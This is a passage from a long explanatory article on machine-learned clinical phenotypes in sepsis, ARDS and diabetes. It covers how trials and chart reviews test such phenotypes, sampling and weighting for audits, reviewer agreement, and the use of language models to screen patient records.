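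Seymour and colleagues used simulations to show how the mix of sepsis phenotypes could change a trial's result. They took data from finished trials, including one of early goal-directed therapy (fluids and drugs given in the first hours to reach set targets), and varied the share of patients with each phenotype. Depending on the mix, the simulated trials of that therapy ranged from a more than 33% chance of showing benefit to a more than 60% chance of showing harm. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise the pattern in *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis* as more harm with more δ patients, the group with shock and the highest mortality.

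The mix of phenotypes in a trial can change its result. In an invented example, if a therapy lowers mortality by 2 percentage points in other patients and raises it by 8 in δ, a trial with 10% δ patients would show a benefit of 1 point, a trial with 20% would show no effect, and one with 40% would show a harm of 2 points. Two hospitals could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both ran the trial perfectly. However, the simulation takes the effect in each phenotype from the original trial. If the difference between phenotypes there was due to chance, running the simulation thousands of times does not make that difference any more likely to be real.

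Treatment effects also differed between groups in other reanalyses. According to Zhang and colleagues, activated protein C, which reduces clotting, helped γ patients (those with more inflammation), while vilobelimab, an antibody that blocks part of the immune response, helped mainly δ patients. Steroids seemed to lower mortality in hyperinflammatory patients and raise it in hypoinflammatory ones. A reanalysis of VANISH, a British trial in septic shock, divided patients by gene activity in their blood. Those whose immune systems seemed to be working more normally died more often on hydrocortisone, a steroid, than on placebo, a possible sign of harm. These analyses define the groups in different ways, so they don't replicate one another, but it is plausible that steroids harm patients with less inflammation or a working immune system.

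Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which patients could belong partly to several SENECA phenotypes, which separated "core" δ patients from marginal ones. Early goal-directed therapy harmed the core δ patients but not the marginal ones. If this holds up, the effect measured in a phenotype may not apply to patients near its border, even when their label is right. The break-even formula would then need a smaller benefit, and perhaps a smaller harm, for those patients. Zhang and colleagues also report that nearly half of patients changed SENECA phenotype when researchers added data on the infecting microbes. A hospital that treated by phenotype might therefore have to reconsider many treatments when the cultures came back.

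### Trials that assign treatment by phenotype

Only a new trial can show whether treatment by phenotype helps, and each trial design measures something different. An enrichment trial enrols a single phenotype and compares a drug with usual care, so it measures the benefit of a correct match but not the harm of a wrong one. A stratified trial randomises patients within every phenotype, so it can measure whether the treatment effect differs between phenotypes. In a strategy trial such as LIVE, one group receives treatment by phenotype and the other receives usual care. This tests the whole process, including its errors, but a null result makes it hard to tell whether the treatments or the phenotype labels failed.

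The most encouraging result so far is from ImmunoSep, a randomised trial in sepsis. Researchers used two blood markers, ferritin and HLA-DR, to find patients with an overactive or an exhausted immune system. They gave the first group anakinra, which blocks an inflammatory signal, and the second interferon-gamma, which stimulates immune cells. Zhang and colleagues report a significant improvement in organ function. This is good evidence for treating these groups, though improved organ function doesn't guarantee better survival. It provides little evidence about phenotypes from clustering, because ImmunoSep used markers directly tied to what the drugs do, and nobody received the drug meant for the other group.

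PEGASUS is the successor to LIVE. In *Personalized mechanical ventilation guided by ultrasound in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome*, Sinnige, Smit and colleagues (2024) plan to enrol 538 patients and classify their lungs by ultrasound at the bedside. The method agreed with CT for 89% of patients. If benefit and harm were the same as in LIVE, an 11% error rate would turn LIVE's null result into a gain of about 4 points. However, sensitivity was 77% and specificity was 100%, so all the errors fell under one label, which was wrong for about 17% of the patients who received it.

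Sinnige and colleagues included a pilot phase of 80 patients to check that staff read the ultrasound images correctly, and they repeat the scan every two to three days in focal patients on tailored ventilation. Both are sensible responses to what went wrong in LIVE. Their trial was still under way in August 2025, according to *The focal index*, a pilot study that replaces the two labels with a number from 0 for evenly spread damage to 200 for highly focal damage. Garberi, Jabaudon and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing heterogeneity and subphenotyping acute respiratory distress syndrome with computed tomography*, show that the pilot study's 36 patients, all with COVID-19, formed a continuous range. If that is typical, some of LIVE's "misclassified" patients may have been in the middle, where neither label was clearly right.

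The main drug trial in ARDS is PANTHER. *The Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* describes it as an adaptive platform trial, in which researchers can test several drugs at once under one protocol and sort patients by phenotype, here hyperinflammatory or hypoinflammatory. The 2025 critique that raised the possibility of a false positive also objects to testing simvastatin, one of PANTHER's drugs, before researchers have better defined which patients might benefit. That objection seems too strong, since a randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the HARP-2 result was real. A related observational study, PHIND, is testing a rapid bedside assay for the two phenotypes in a planned 480 patients, because doctors can't wait days to learn a patient's phenotype.

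Zhang and colleagues list a randomised trial in sepsis that compares intravenous saline with balanced crystalloids (fluids whose salts are closer to those in blood) in a phenotype called group D. These patients have low temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure in their first eight hours in hospital. In an earlier analysis, group D patients died less often when given balanced crystalloids. The trial can test whether that benefit is real, but because it enrols only group D, it won't show whether balanced crystalloids work better in these patients than in others.

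### Predicting the response without phenotypes

A doctor could try to predict directly which drug will work best for a patient, without using a phenotype. *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (Dennis, Shields and colleagues, 2019) used data from two large completed trials to compare this approach with using phenotypes.

The first trial, ADOPT, had randomly assigned 4,351 newly diagnosed patients to metformin, a sulfonylurea or a thiazolidinedione. Dennis and colleagues repeated the clustering behind the Swedish diabetes groups and found that the groups responded differently to the drugs. The table gives the cumulative three-year fall in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, for two of the groups.

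| Group | Metformin | Sulfonylurea | Thiazolidinedione |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe insulin-resistant | 16.1 | 15.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild age-related | 12.8 | 16.1 | 9.1 |

The thiazolidinedione did better than the sulfonylurea by 3.9 mmol/mol in the first group and worse by 7.0 mmol/mol in the second, a treatment interaction of 10.9 mmol/mol. This result comes from randomised data, and few machine-learned phenotypes have evidence as good.

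Dennis and colleagues then built a model that predicted each patient's response to each drug from only sex, age at diagnosis, body mass index and starting HbA1c. They tested this model and the clusters in the second trial, RECORD, which had 4,447 patients. For each approach, they compared patients who happened to have received a drug predicted to be best, or within 3 mmol/mol of the best, with patients who had received a drug predicted to be worse. The difference in HbA1c over three years was 1.8 mmol/mol using the clusters and 3.9 mmol/mol using the simple features. The simple features also did better with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 4 mmol/mol.

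The clusters predict less accurately than the features because they give everyone in a group the same prediction, even when a patient's own measurements suggest a different drug. In ADOPT, clusters explained 15% to 20% of the variation in response, depending on the drug, while the features explained 32% to 35%. The gap was even larger for kidney disease. A standard estimate of kidney function at the start scored 0.90 for predicting who would develop it, compared with 0.58 for the clusters, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

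Group membership was also less stable than one might expect from the interaction. When Dennis and colleagues assigned the ADOPT patients to the original Swedish centroids, only 58% stayed in the group that ADOPT's own clustering had given them. For some of the other 42%, the recommended drug would have changed. With a direct prediction of each patient's response, a small error in the patient's weight would change the recommended drug only when the predicted responses were close, so the error should make little difference to how well the patient responds.

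The rival model had an advantage over the diabetes clusters because it was trained on drug responses and they weren't. That makes the comparison unfair as a test of how well the clusters describe the disease, but a doctor choosing a drug still has good reason to use the better predictor. A stronger objection is that the study measured blood sugar in overwhelmingly white patients taking older drugs, so it couldn't test newer classes such as SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists. Clusters might still do better for some other outcome, although nothing in these results suggests it.

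Dennis and colleagues accept that discrete groups can guide treatment when they have discrete causes. Their example is monogenic diabetes, where a genetic test identifies the type, the types don't overlap, and different types need different treatments. But if nobody has recognised that a patient's diabetes is monogenic, both approaches will recommend a drug for type 2 diabetes.

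## How clinicians review phenotypes and patient records

Treatment by phenotype helps on average only if the share of wrong labels stays below the break-even rate. Clinicians can't measure that share from the clusters, so they have to read patient records. Before they do, they have to write down what would make a label correct. A hospital or research group can run this review in stages, starting before anyone clusters the data.

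### Choosing the variables

Experts first check whether each proposed variable describes the patient's body or only the care the patient received. The difference can be hard to see in hospital codes. Parsons, Barlow and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling scalable clinical interpretation of machine learning (ML)-based phenotypes*, clustered patients with heart failure or stroke from two NHS hospital trusts in England. One of the stroke clusterings used a code for an X-ray or scan of a single body area, which means nothing to a stroke doctor, so the team deleted the code. They also merged codes that differed only in whether a patient took a drug on the ward or at home. They combined the code for a CT scan with codes for the arteries of the head and neck to create a variable that doctors recognise, a CT scan of the brain's blood vessels.

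Low blood sodium is a known sign of severe heart failure, but when sodium divided the heart failure patients, Parsons and colleagues treated this as a likely data bias because sodium is a routine test. The experts should check what the variable records, and exclude it only if it shows that someone ran the test but not the result. They should also ask when each test came into use. If a hospital replaced one heart failure blood test with another, the program may separate patients by the year they were admitted.

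Experts can also supply knowledge. In the asthma study, Mayer and colleagues assumed that about 80% of patients with a raised eosinophil count have T2-high asthma. They assumed that only 70% of patients with a low count don't have it, because asthma drugs can lower the count. Of the patients with a measured count, 53% had a raised one, so the two assumptions imply that 0.53 × 0.80 + 0.47 × 0.30, or about 56%, have T2-high asthma. Researchers think the true figure is around 50%, so the assumptions are at least compatible with each other. If they had implied 90%, one of them would probably have been wrong.

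An assumption that goes into the model can't count as a finding when it comes out. It is no surprise that the T2-high class had more eosinophils. The class also had more than twice as much IgE, an allergy antibody, and this is better evidence, because Mayer and colleagues had made no strong assumption about it. (Only 8% of patients had an IgE test, so it is still fairly weak.)

The inputs to the asthma model also included yearly rates of asthma visits and prescriptions. Patients in the T2-high class had 4.1 asthma visits a year, compared with 1.8 for the others, which may be why the class looked like uncontrolled asthma. A team looking for a type of inflammation would leave these rates out, but a team looking for patients who need more help might keep them.

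### Reviewing the phenotype

After the clustering, the reviewers get a short profile of each phenotype with the number of patients, the range of each variable compared with the other phenotypes, and the share of values that are missing. They also get perhaps ten full records. Some should come from patients near the centroid, who are typical of the group, and some from patients picked at random, because patients near the centroid make any group look more uniform than it is. The profile should leave out mortality at first, since almost any explanation sounds plausible for a group in which many patients die.

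The reviewers then write down which disease process the phenotype could reflect and what evidence would prove them wrong. Here is an invented example for a sepsis phenotype with high creatinine.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What process could this phenotype reflect? | The infection has recently damaged the kidneys |
| What should a member's record show? | Creatinine at least 1.5 times its level before the infection |
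| What would rule out a patient? | Creatinine just as high months earlier, or long-term dialysis |
| What would refute the phenotype? | More than a third of its members had the same kidney function before the infection |

Patients in SENECA's β phenotype were older, with more chronic illness and kidney trouble, so a reviewer could reasonably ask how many of them simply had long-standing kidney disease. The clustering used only values from the first six hours in hospital, so it couldn't show this. A clinician with the full record can often find out in a minute by looking up an earlier blood test.

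Reviewers who only have to say whether a phenotype makes sense tend not to give a definite answer. In *Phenotype Instance Verification and Evaluation Tool (PIVET)* (Henderson, 2018), three doctors judged 80 phenotypes, each a list of diagnoses and drugs that a program had extracted from the records of 7,744 patients. They called 11 clinically meaningful, 7 not meaningful and 62 (78%) possibly meaningful. Asking reviewers to name a disease process and a refuting finding should produce more useful answers, because a phenotype isn't ready for use if a reviewer can't name either.

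When doctors can work out the disease process from a patient's record, the team can compare it directly with the clusters. In *Unsupervised Global CBC/RUO/CPD Phenotyping Identifies Haematological Clusters*, Altememi, Favaloro and colleagues (2026) used blood counts to sort 241,591 specimens from a Sydney hospital into four clusters. For 225 specimens with low platelets, they then compared the clusters with the cause that the patient's record supported, such as destruction of platelets in the blood or too little platelet production in the bone marrow.

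The adjusted Rand index was 0.14, which is better than chance but low. A doctor who guessed the most common cause in each cluster would have been right for 59% of the specimens. Altememi and colleagues conclude that the clusters can be used to generate hypotheses but aren't enough for a diagnosis on their own, which seems right. Specimens with very low platelet counts did cluster together, so the clusters may reflect the severity of the shortage more than its cause.

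### Reducing the amount to read

Analysts can easily produce more phenotypes than clinicians can review. Parsons and colleagues tried different clustering methods, data formats and numbers of clusters. This gave them more than 100 reports, so they developed several ways to shorten the review.

One way to reduce the number of reports to review is to combine the results of several cluster analyses. For the heart failure patients from Oxford, ten analyses had produced 72 clusters. The program listed which of the 72 each patient belonged to, then grouped patients whose lists were nearly the same. This left two reports to read, one with three groups and one with five. The method depends on the analyses grouping patients in similar ways. For the Oxford stroke patients, it worked only on the results of one of the two clustering algorithms.

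Another way to review clusters is to rank them by outcomes clinicians care about. Parsons and colleagues scored each stroke cluster by how strongly its patients differed from the rest in deaths, bleeding and further strokes, then examined the highest-scoring clusters. They warn that the team must set the ranking rules before the analysis. Even then, the top cluster will look more distinctive than it is. If 71 clusters had no real difference in mortality, three or four would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. Reviewers therefore need to see the difference again in new patients before they count it as evidence.

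Parsons and colleagues also trained simple decision trees to reproduce the clusters, so that a clinician could read a few yes-or-no rules instead of a long table. For one set of heart failure clusters, the tree's balanced accuracy was 0.995. For a stroke cluster with higher mortality, it was 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A new tree that separated that cluster from all other patients reached 0.66, but the patients it selected no longer had significantly higher mortality. A clinician who reads an inaccurate tree is reviewing a different group of patients from the original cluster, so reports should show each tree's accuracy next to its rules.

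To save work, PIVET checks phenotypes against published medical articles. It counts the articles in which items from a phenotype appear together and divides by the number expected by chance. This ratio is called lift. Suppose 8,000 of 400,000 articles mention kidney failure and 5,000 mention a certain drug. If the two were unrelated, about 8,000 × 5,000 / 400,000 = 100 articles would mention both. If 600 do, the lift is 6. PIVET calculates lift for pairs and larger sets of items, and a statistical model then uses the results to classify the phenotype as meaningful or not. PIVET processed the 80 phenotypes in under two hours, compared with 17 hours for its predecessor.

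Henderson reports an F1 score of 0.91 for PIVET. This score combines the share of "meaningful" verdicts that are right with the share of meaningful phenotypes that the tool finds, and 1 is perfect. The evaluation left out the 62 doubtful phenotypes and added some that experts had designed. Of the 45 it used, only 7 were not meaningful. A program that called all 45 meaningful would be right 84% of the time and miss none, for an F1 score of 0.92. So the score doesn't show that PIVET can recognise a meaningless phenotype, which is what reviewers need it to do.

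The idea behind PIVET also has problems. Two terms can appear together in an article that finds no link between them, and a new phenotype will have few articles about it. PIVET may be useful for finding background reading on a phenotype, but a low score is a poor reason to reject one.

### Reading the charts

The answers from the phenotype review become the written reference standard for chart review, in which clinicians judge whether individual patients have the right label. A team could proceed like this:

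1. Two or three clinicians turn the answers into a standard of a page or two, which describes every phenotype and the findings that rule a patient in or out.
2. The reviewers practise on about 20 charts that won't count towards the result. They discuss their disagreements, correct the standard and then stop changing it.
3. An analyst prepares the records. The reviewers get everything up to a fixed time, such as 72 hours after arrival, but not the tool's label, its assignment probability, any treatment that followed from the label, or whether the patient survived.
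4. Two clinicians read each record separately. Each chooses a phenotype or "none of these" and notes the finding that decided it.
5. The analyst compares their choices with the tool's label, so each patient ends up as "right", "wrong" or "fits none".
6. A third clinician settles the cases in which the two reviewers differ. The analyst keeps the original answers, which show how far the reviewers agreed.

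Reviewers choose a phenotype without seeing the computer's label, which stops them from simply agreeing with it. They can also answer "fits none", because the tool had to assign every patient to a phenotype. If many patients fit none, a phenotype may be missing, or the case definition may include people with other diseases.

The cut-off time in step 3 should be late enough to include results that show what the patient had, such as a blood culture, even if the tool didn't have them when it assigned the label. The review then measures whether the label was right rather than whether it was a reasonable guess at the time.

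In *Evaluating Phenotype Definitions*, a chapter of a textbook on clinical trials, Richesson, Wiley and colleagues define a gold standard as the best classification available, not necessarily the true one. They call initial reviewer training crucial but note that most studies don't describe it. They add that the best source of information depends on the condition. A laboratory value is sometimes enough, while for a mental illness the best source is often the patient.

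Their chapter is about case definitions, but the advice also applies to phenotypes, as does their warning to distinguish a finding that was absent from one that nobody looked for. The written standard can include rules for such gaps. For example, if a patient has no HbA1c result but a doctor has recorded poorly controlled blood sugar, the reviewers could assume that HbA1c was high. If the record contains no relevant evidence, they should say so rather than guess.

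Even careful review can produce unsuitable labels if the standard is vague. In *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop*, a study partly by staff of a health data company, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) had three clinicians agree on labels for intensive care records. The clinicians were instructed to answer yes if the patient had the disease, had it recently or was at risk of it. That may be fine for finding people to invite to a study, but someone at risk of a disease doesn't need the treatment for it.

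The same review also gives a real example of wrongly included patients. For cachexia, the severe weight loss that can come with cancer, Zhang and colleagues selected 200 records of patients who were supposed to have cancer, but had to discard 11 because those patients didn't have it.

How doubtful answers are handled can change a result substantially. *Beyond Phecodes* (2025) tested PheMAP, a knowledge base that links diseases to many kinds of medical terms. The researchers used it to search 3.5 million patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for people who seemed to have one of four conditions but had no diagnosis code for it. Experts then read the charts of randomly chosen patients from each group and classified each patient as positive, possibly positive or negative.

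| Condition | Positive or possibly positive | Positive, leaving out the "possibly" cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 100% | not given |
| Hearing loss | 100% | not given |
| Type 2 diabetes | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Prostate cancer | 85.0% | 81.3% |

Neither column shows the share of patients who definitely had the condition, but it can be calculated from the two together. For prostate cancer, 15% of the patients were negative, and positives made up 81.3% of those who were either positive or negative. This means about 65% of all the patients were positive, and the other 20% were "possibly positive". For diabetes, 80% were definitely positive. An audit should report each answer separately, because a tool that is right for 85% of patients is quite different from one that is right for 65% and might be right for another 20%.

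These percentages match a review of 20 charts per condition (17 of 20 is 85%, and 13 of 16 is 81.3%), though a larger sample could also produce them. If reviewers read 20 charts per condition, the perfect result for dementia is still compatible with a true error rate of 14%.

### Choosing which charts to read

Reviewers who read charts at random may learn that a tool is good on average but learn almost nothing about the patients it is most likely to harm. Suppose that 90% of a tool's patients are clear cases, with 2% of their labels wrong, and that 10% are borderline, with 30% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. A random sample of 100 charts would include only about ten borderline patients, perhaps three of them with a wrong label. That result is compatible with a true error rate among borderline patients of anywhere from 7% to 65%.

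The remedy is to read more charts from the borderline group than its size would justify, and to correct for this afterwards.

| | Clear | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 90% | 10% |
| Charts read | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong labels found | 1 | 15 |
| Error rate | 2% | 30% |
| Weight of each chart | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The reviewers found 16 wrong labels in 100 charts, but 16% is far too high as an estimate for all patients, because half of the charts came from the borderline tenth of patients. To correct for this, each chart is weighted by its group's share of patients divided by its group's share of charts. The 1 error among the other patients has a weight of 1.8, and the 15 errors among borderline patients have a weight of 0.2 each, so the correct estimate is 1 × 1.8 + 15 × 0.2 = 4.8 errors per 100 patients. The plausible range for the error rate among borderline patients has narrowed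 to between 18% and 45%. The overall estimate is also slightly more precise, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the random sample.

Borderline patients are only one kind of edge case, so the team may want separate groups for others, such as patients far from every centroid or patients with filled-in values. The review should always include some charts from patients who raise no suspicion, because reviewers would otherwise miss any unexpected problems in those charts.

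Some labels may be wrong even if reviewers find no errors in a sample of charts. If a fraction *p* of labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random charts contain no wrong label is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The true error rate could therefore still be about 1% if reviewers find no errors in 300 charts, or 6% if they find none in 50.

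Even if the 50 clear charts had contained no errors, the true error rate in the clear group could still be 6%. Because the group holds 90% of patients, that would add 5.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. A more precise estimate requires reading more charts. At 20 minutes a chart, two clinicians who each read 300 charts would need 200 hours in total.

Zhang and colleagues needed uneven sampling because their diseases were rare. Only 63 of the 29,339 records in their test set had the codes for lupus nephritis, a kidney disease, so a random 100 charts would most likely have contained no coded case. They first trained a rough classifier, then sampled 25 records from each of four groups: those marked as the disease by both the classifier and the codes, by the classifier only, by the codes only, and by neither. The clinicians judged 62 of the 100 to have the disease or be at risk of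 it.

On these 100 records, the final classifier had an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.86 for the codes. These scores apply to an artificial mix of patients, not the hospital's. Nearly all of the 29,339 records were probably in the group that neither method had marked, so each of the 25 charts reviewed from that group represents about 1,000 records. One missed case among the 25 would suggest about 1,000 missed cases overall, and even if there were none, up to about 11% of the group could still have the disease. Weighting can correct for the uneven sampling, but estimates for this group would still be imprecise because they rest on only 25 charts.

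The platelet study has a milder form of the same problem. Altememi and colleagues took 25 specimens from each of nine groups, defined by three preliminary clusters and three ranges of platelet count. A third of the reviewed specimens therefore came from the lowest range, but only about a fifth of all specimens with low platelets were in that range. The adjusted Rand index of 0.14 applies to the sample, and the index for all specimens with low platelets could be higher or lower.

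They also sampled specimens rather than patients. Patients had about four specimens each on average, and one had 163, so some of the 225 sampled specimens may have come from the same person. Reviewers learn less from two charts for one patient than from charts for two patients, so an audit should sample patients first and then one label from each.

### Language models as chart readers

A language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, can read a long record much faster than a clinician. It could help reviewers by finding the relevant passages, or by screening thousands of charts for the ones people should see. Whether it helps or misleads depends largely on what the team asks it to look for.

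Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Computational Phenotyping of Long Covid*, used a large language model to look for phenotypes among 13,511 people in a study of Long COVID. The researchers started with a hypothesis, and the model searched the data of up to 20 participants at a time for evidence to support it. If the evidence didn't fit, the researchers changed the hypothesis or the variables and tried again. The evidence didn't fit the hypothesis that people recover over time, or one linking single vaccine doses to symptoms. The search ended when a hypothesis linking symptoms to the total number of doses fit the evidence.

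A search that continues until a hypothesis fits will nearly always find one, whether or not it is true. Wang and colleagues followed their search with statistical tests, but the main test was circular. They had defined their three phenotypes by whether a symptom score stayed below 12, fell below 12 or stayed above it, which almost guaranteed their finding that the phenotypes differed strongly in their highest symptom score. People in the healthiest group had also received more vaccine doses (3.4 on average, against 1.8 in the sickest). That comparison isn't circular, but the healthiest group had milder symptoms to begin with, so it doesn't show that the vaccine made the difference.

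For an audit, it makes more sense for the team to give the model the written standard and ask for any passage that would rule the patient *out* of the assigned phenotype, with its date and location in the record so that a reviewer can check it. For the kidney phenotype, this might be a clinic letter from last year that mentions poor kidney function. A reviewer can quickly reject a passage that the model has misread. Overlooked passages are more dangerous because a reviewer who reads only the extracts won't notice that they are missing. So clinicians should still read some charts in full without the model's help.

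When a model selects charts for review, reviewers should sample from both the flagged and unflagged groups and weight the results, as with borderline patients. Suppose a model screens 10,000 records and flags 500 as suspicious, and that 40% of the flagged labels and 2% of the others are wrong. There are then 200 wrong labels among the flagged patients and 190 among the rest. Although a flagged label is 20 times as likely to be wrong, reviewers who read only the flagged charts would miss almost half of the errors.

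Before relying on a model, the team can test it on charts that clinicians have already judged under the same standard. The test should include plenty of borderline patients, because a model that agrees with clinicians on easy charts may still fail on harder ones, where a second opinion is worth having. To protect participants' data, Wang and colleagues ran a local model on a rented cloud machine. A hospital would probably need a similar arrangement or a strict agreement with the model's supplier.

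### Acting on the findings

After a review, the team can redefine the phenotype, let the tool leave some patients unclassified, restrict its use, or abandon it. The team should agree in advance which results would lead to which decision, because people who have spent a year on a phenotype will look for reasons to keep it.

Changing the case definition makes sense when the wrong labels share a cause that can be fixed. Parsons and colleagues found a cluster of heart failure patients in Oxford who had no blood tests. Clinicians thought this very unlikely in acute heart failure, where blood tests are routine, and a closer look showed that many of these patients had come in for day procedures such as a heart scan. The case definition had wrongly included them, so the team removed them and ran the clustering again.

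Each round of changes makes the clusters look more sensible to the experts, but that doesn't prove the clusters are right. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of curation is somewhat subjective. After the team redefines a cluster, the old chart review no longer applies, so the team needs to review new charts, preferably from patients whose records weren't used to make the changes. It should also record every version it tried.

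If the errors are concentrated among borderline patients, the tool can return "unclassified" for them. In the earlier example, the treatment lowers mortality by 5 percentage points when it matches the patient's phenotype and raises it by 15 when it doesn't, so it breaks even at an error rate of 25%.

| Patients | Wrong labels | Average change in mortality if treated by label |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 4.6 points lower |
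| Borderline | 30% | 1.0 point higher |

Treating everyone by phenotype would lower overall mortality by about 4.0 points. Giving the borderline patients usual care instead would make that reduction 4.1 points. The extra output therefore barely changes the average, but it spares borderline patients a treatment policy that does them more harm than good.

The chart review in the example can't prove this, though, because its range for the borderline patients (18% to 45%) includes the break-even rate. Telling 30% from 25% with confidence would take more than 300 borderline charts. Until someone has read that many, the cautious choice is to leave these patients unclassified.

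In the asthma study, the simple rule that Mayer and colleagues compared with their model left 14.7% of patients "indeterminate", mostly because they lacked the necessary tests. The model gave all of these patients a probability, and at a cut-off of 0.5 it put 89.5% of them in the group without T2-high asthma. Mayer and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model classifies everyone, and for research it is, because no patient drops out of the analysis. For treatment, "indeterminate" may be more useful, because the doctor then knows to order an eosinophil count.

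An "unclassified" output needs two thresholds, one for the margin between the two most likely phenotypes and one for the distance to the nearest centroid, because a patient can be far from every phenotype and still have a large margin. The team should choose both thresholds using one set of reviewed charts and check them on another. It should also report which patients end up unclassified, because if they are mainly people with few earlier tests, the tool will be least useful to those who already get the least care.

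Restricting use makes sense when a phenotype works for some patients or purposes but not others. A hospital might exclude pregnant patients, or accept a label only when the laboratory has measured every important variable. Mayer and colleagues restrict the purpose instead. They suggest using the probabilities to find similar patients for further study, such as when recruiting for a trial.

A team should abandon a phenotype rather than repair it if the reviewers can't say what disease process it reflects, if the finding they wrote down as refuting it turns out to be common, or if labels are often wrong even among the clear patients and the errors have no common cause. Doctors could still directly use the blood tests and other measurements that went into it.

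## How reliable the reviewers are

Reviewers sometimes reject correct labels and accept wrong ones, so a chart review can misstate a tool's error rate. Suppose 20% of a tool's labels are wrong and a reviewer misjudges one chart in ten. The reviewer will reject 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones, and will report an error rate of 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%. With the earlier benefit of 5 points and harm of 15, tailoring breaks even at 25%, so the hospital would abandon a tool that helps on average. Now suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, but the reviewers see the labels before judging the charts and accept half of the wrong ones because they trust the computer. They will report 15%, and the hospital will adopt a tool that does more harm than good.

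### How far experts agree

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) shows how much specialists can differ. The study used grades from 11 intensive care consultants, who had each rated the same 60 records from a Glasgow hospital from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record held six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive care database. Half were from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half were from the last hour before a patient died.

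| Comparison | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Glasgow records | 0.38 |
| The 11 models on the new records | 0.24 |
| Only patients about to leave alive | 0.17 |
| Only patients about to die | 0.27 |

Kappa between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. These figures probably exaggerate how much the consultants themselves would have disagreed about the new patients, because each model learned from only 60 examples. Ordinary kappa also counts a difference between A and B as heavily as one between A and E. Still, 0.38 is low for consultants at one hospital who were looking at the same six numbers.

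The consultants seem to have disagreed mainly because they applied different rules, not because they were careless. One gave the middle grade, C, to 2 of the 60 records and E to 6, while another gave C to 22 and E to 1. A model could reproduce either consultant's grades fairly well, so each had probably applied their own rule consistently. A written standard could fix this kind of disagreement, but telling reviewers to be careful would not.

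Specialists in other fields do no better. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite kappas of 0.34 for pathologists classifying breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.085 for annotators looking for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports. The low agreement on pneumonia is a concern for sepsis and ARDS, since pneumonia is a common cause of both. They also note that experts still dispute the definition of sepsis, so two reviewers could read a chart the same way and disagree about whether the patient belongs in the study.

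The LIVE trial's misread scans give a rough estimate of how often doctors agree on the pattern of lung damage in ARDS. In the tailored group, the bedside doctors and the later reviewers agreed on 156 of 196 patients, or 80%. The bedside doctors had called half of the patients focal, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was about 0.59.

Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tested its six cases on other doctors before an experiment on sepsis treatment, and they agreed with 93% of the ratings of a treatment as safe or unsafe. If a third of the ratings were "unsafe", that would be a kappa of about 0.84. The researchers used extreme doses as their unsafe examples, so ordinary cases would be harder. But it's plausible that doctors agree more readily on what would hurt a patient than on which of several grades to give the patient.

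### Explanations for almost any cluster

Experts can agree and still be wrong, particularly when judging whether a cluster makes sense. A trained clinician knows so many links between organs, infections and drugs that they can find a plausible explanation for almost any combination of abnormal results.

*Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions*, the study in which two clinical experts confirmed three clusters with a silhouette score of only 0.26, illustrates the danger. According to its text, phenotype A has markedly raised urea (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and needs treatment that puts the kidneys first. Phenotype C supposedly has reduced urea, low blood pressure and strong inflammation. The study's own tables give different values:

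| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen, Chinese patients | 17.3 | 13.8 | 21 |
| Blood urea nitrogen, American patients | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| Systolic blood pressure, Chinese patients | 128 | 102 | 92 |
| Systolic blood pressure, American patients | 108 | 100 | 120 |

Urea is highest in C in both countries and lowest in A among the American patients, so a doctor who followed the reasonable-sounding description of A as the kidney phenotype would direct kidney treatment at the wrong group. Low blood pressure helps define C in China, but in the American data C has the highest blood pressure of the three phenotypes.

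The experts' confirmation suggests that the three groups contained nothing medically absurd, such as a cluster produced by an error in units, because clinicians are good at spotting such problems. But it can't show that three groups are better than two or four unless the experts also judged those alternatives, which the study doesn't report. It also can't show that the patients fall into separate groups at all, because a silhouette score of 0.26 means that many of them lie near a border between groups, and a summary of each group's average values doesn't show this.

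A panel's endorsement would mean more if the panel had also been asked to judge meaningless phenotypes. An analyst can create these by shuffling each variable separately among the patients, so that one patient's creatinine ends up beside another's platelets and a third's temperature. Shuffling preserves each variable's range but removes the links between variables. K-means will still divide the shuffled patients into four groups, each with a profile of some high values and some low ones.

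The analyst then mixes the four real profiles with four shuffled ones, in the same format and in random order, and asks each expert to pick the four real ones. There are 70 ways to choose four profiles from eight, so an expert who guesses has a 1.4% chance of getting all four right. Getting at least three right is much weaker evidence that an expert can recognize the real profiles, since an expert who guesses has a 24% chance of doing so.

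The experts should also say which profiles they find clinically meaningful and what disease process each could reflect. Suppose that over several such rounds they call 80% of real profiles meaningful, but also 70% of shuffled ones. If a new profile had a 50% chance of being real, their calling it meaningful would raise that chance only to 53%. If they had called only 20% of the shuffled profiles meaningful, the chance would rise to 80%.

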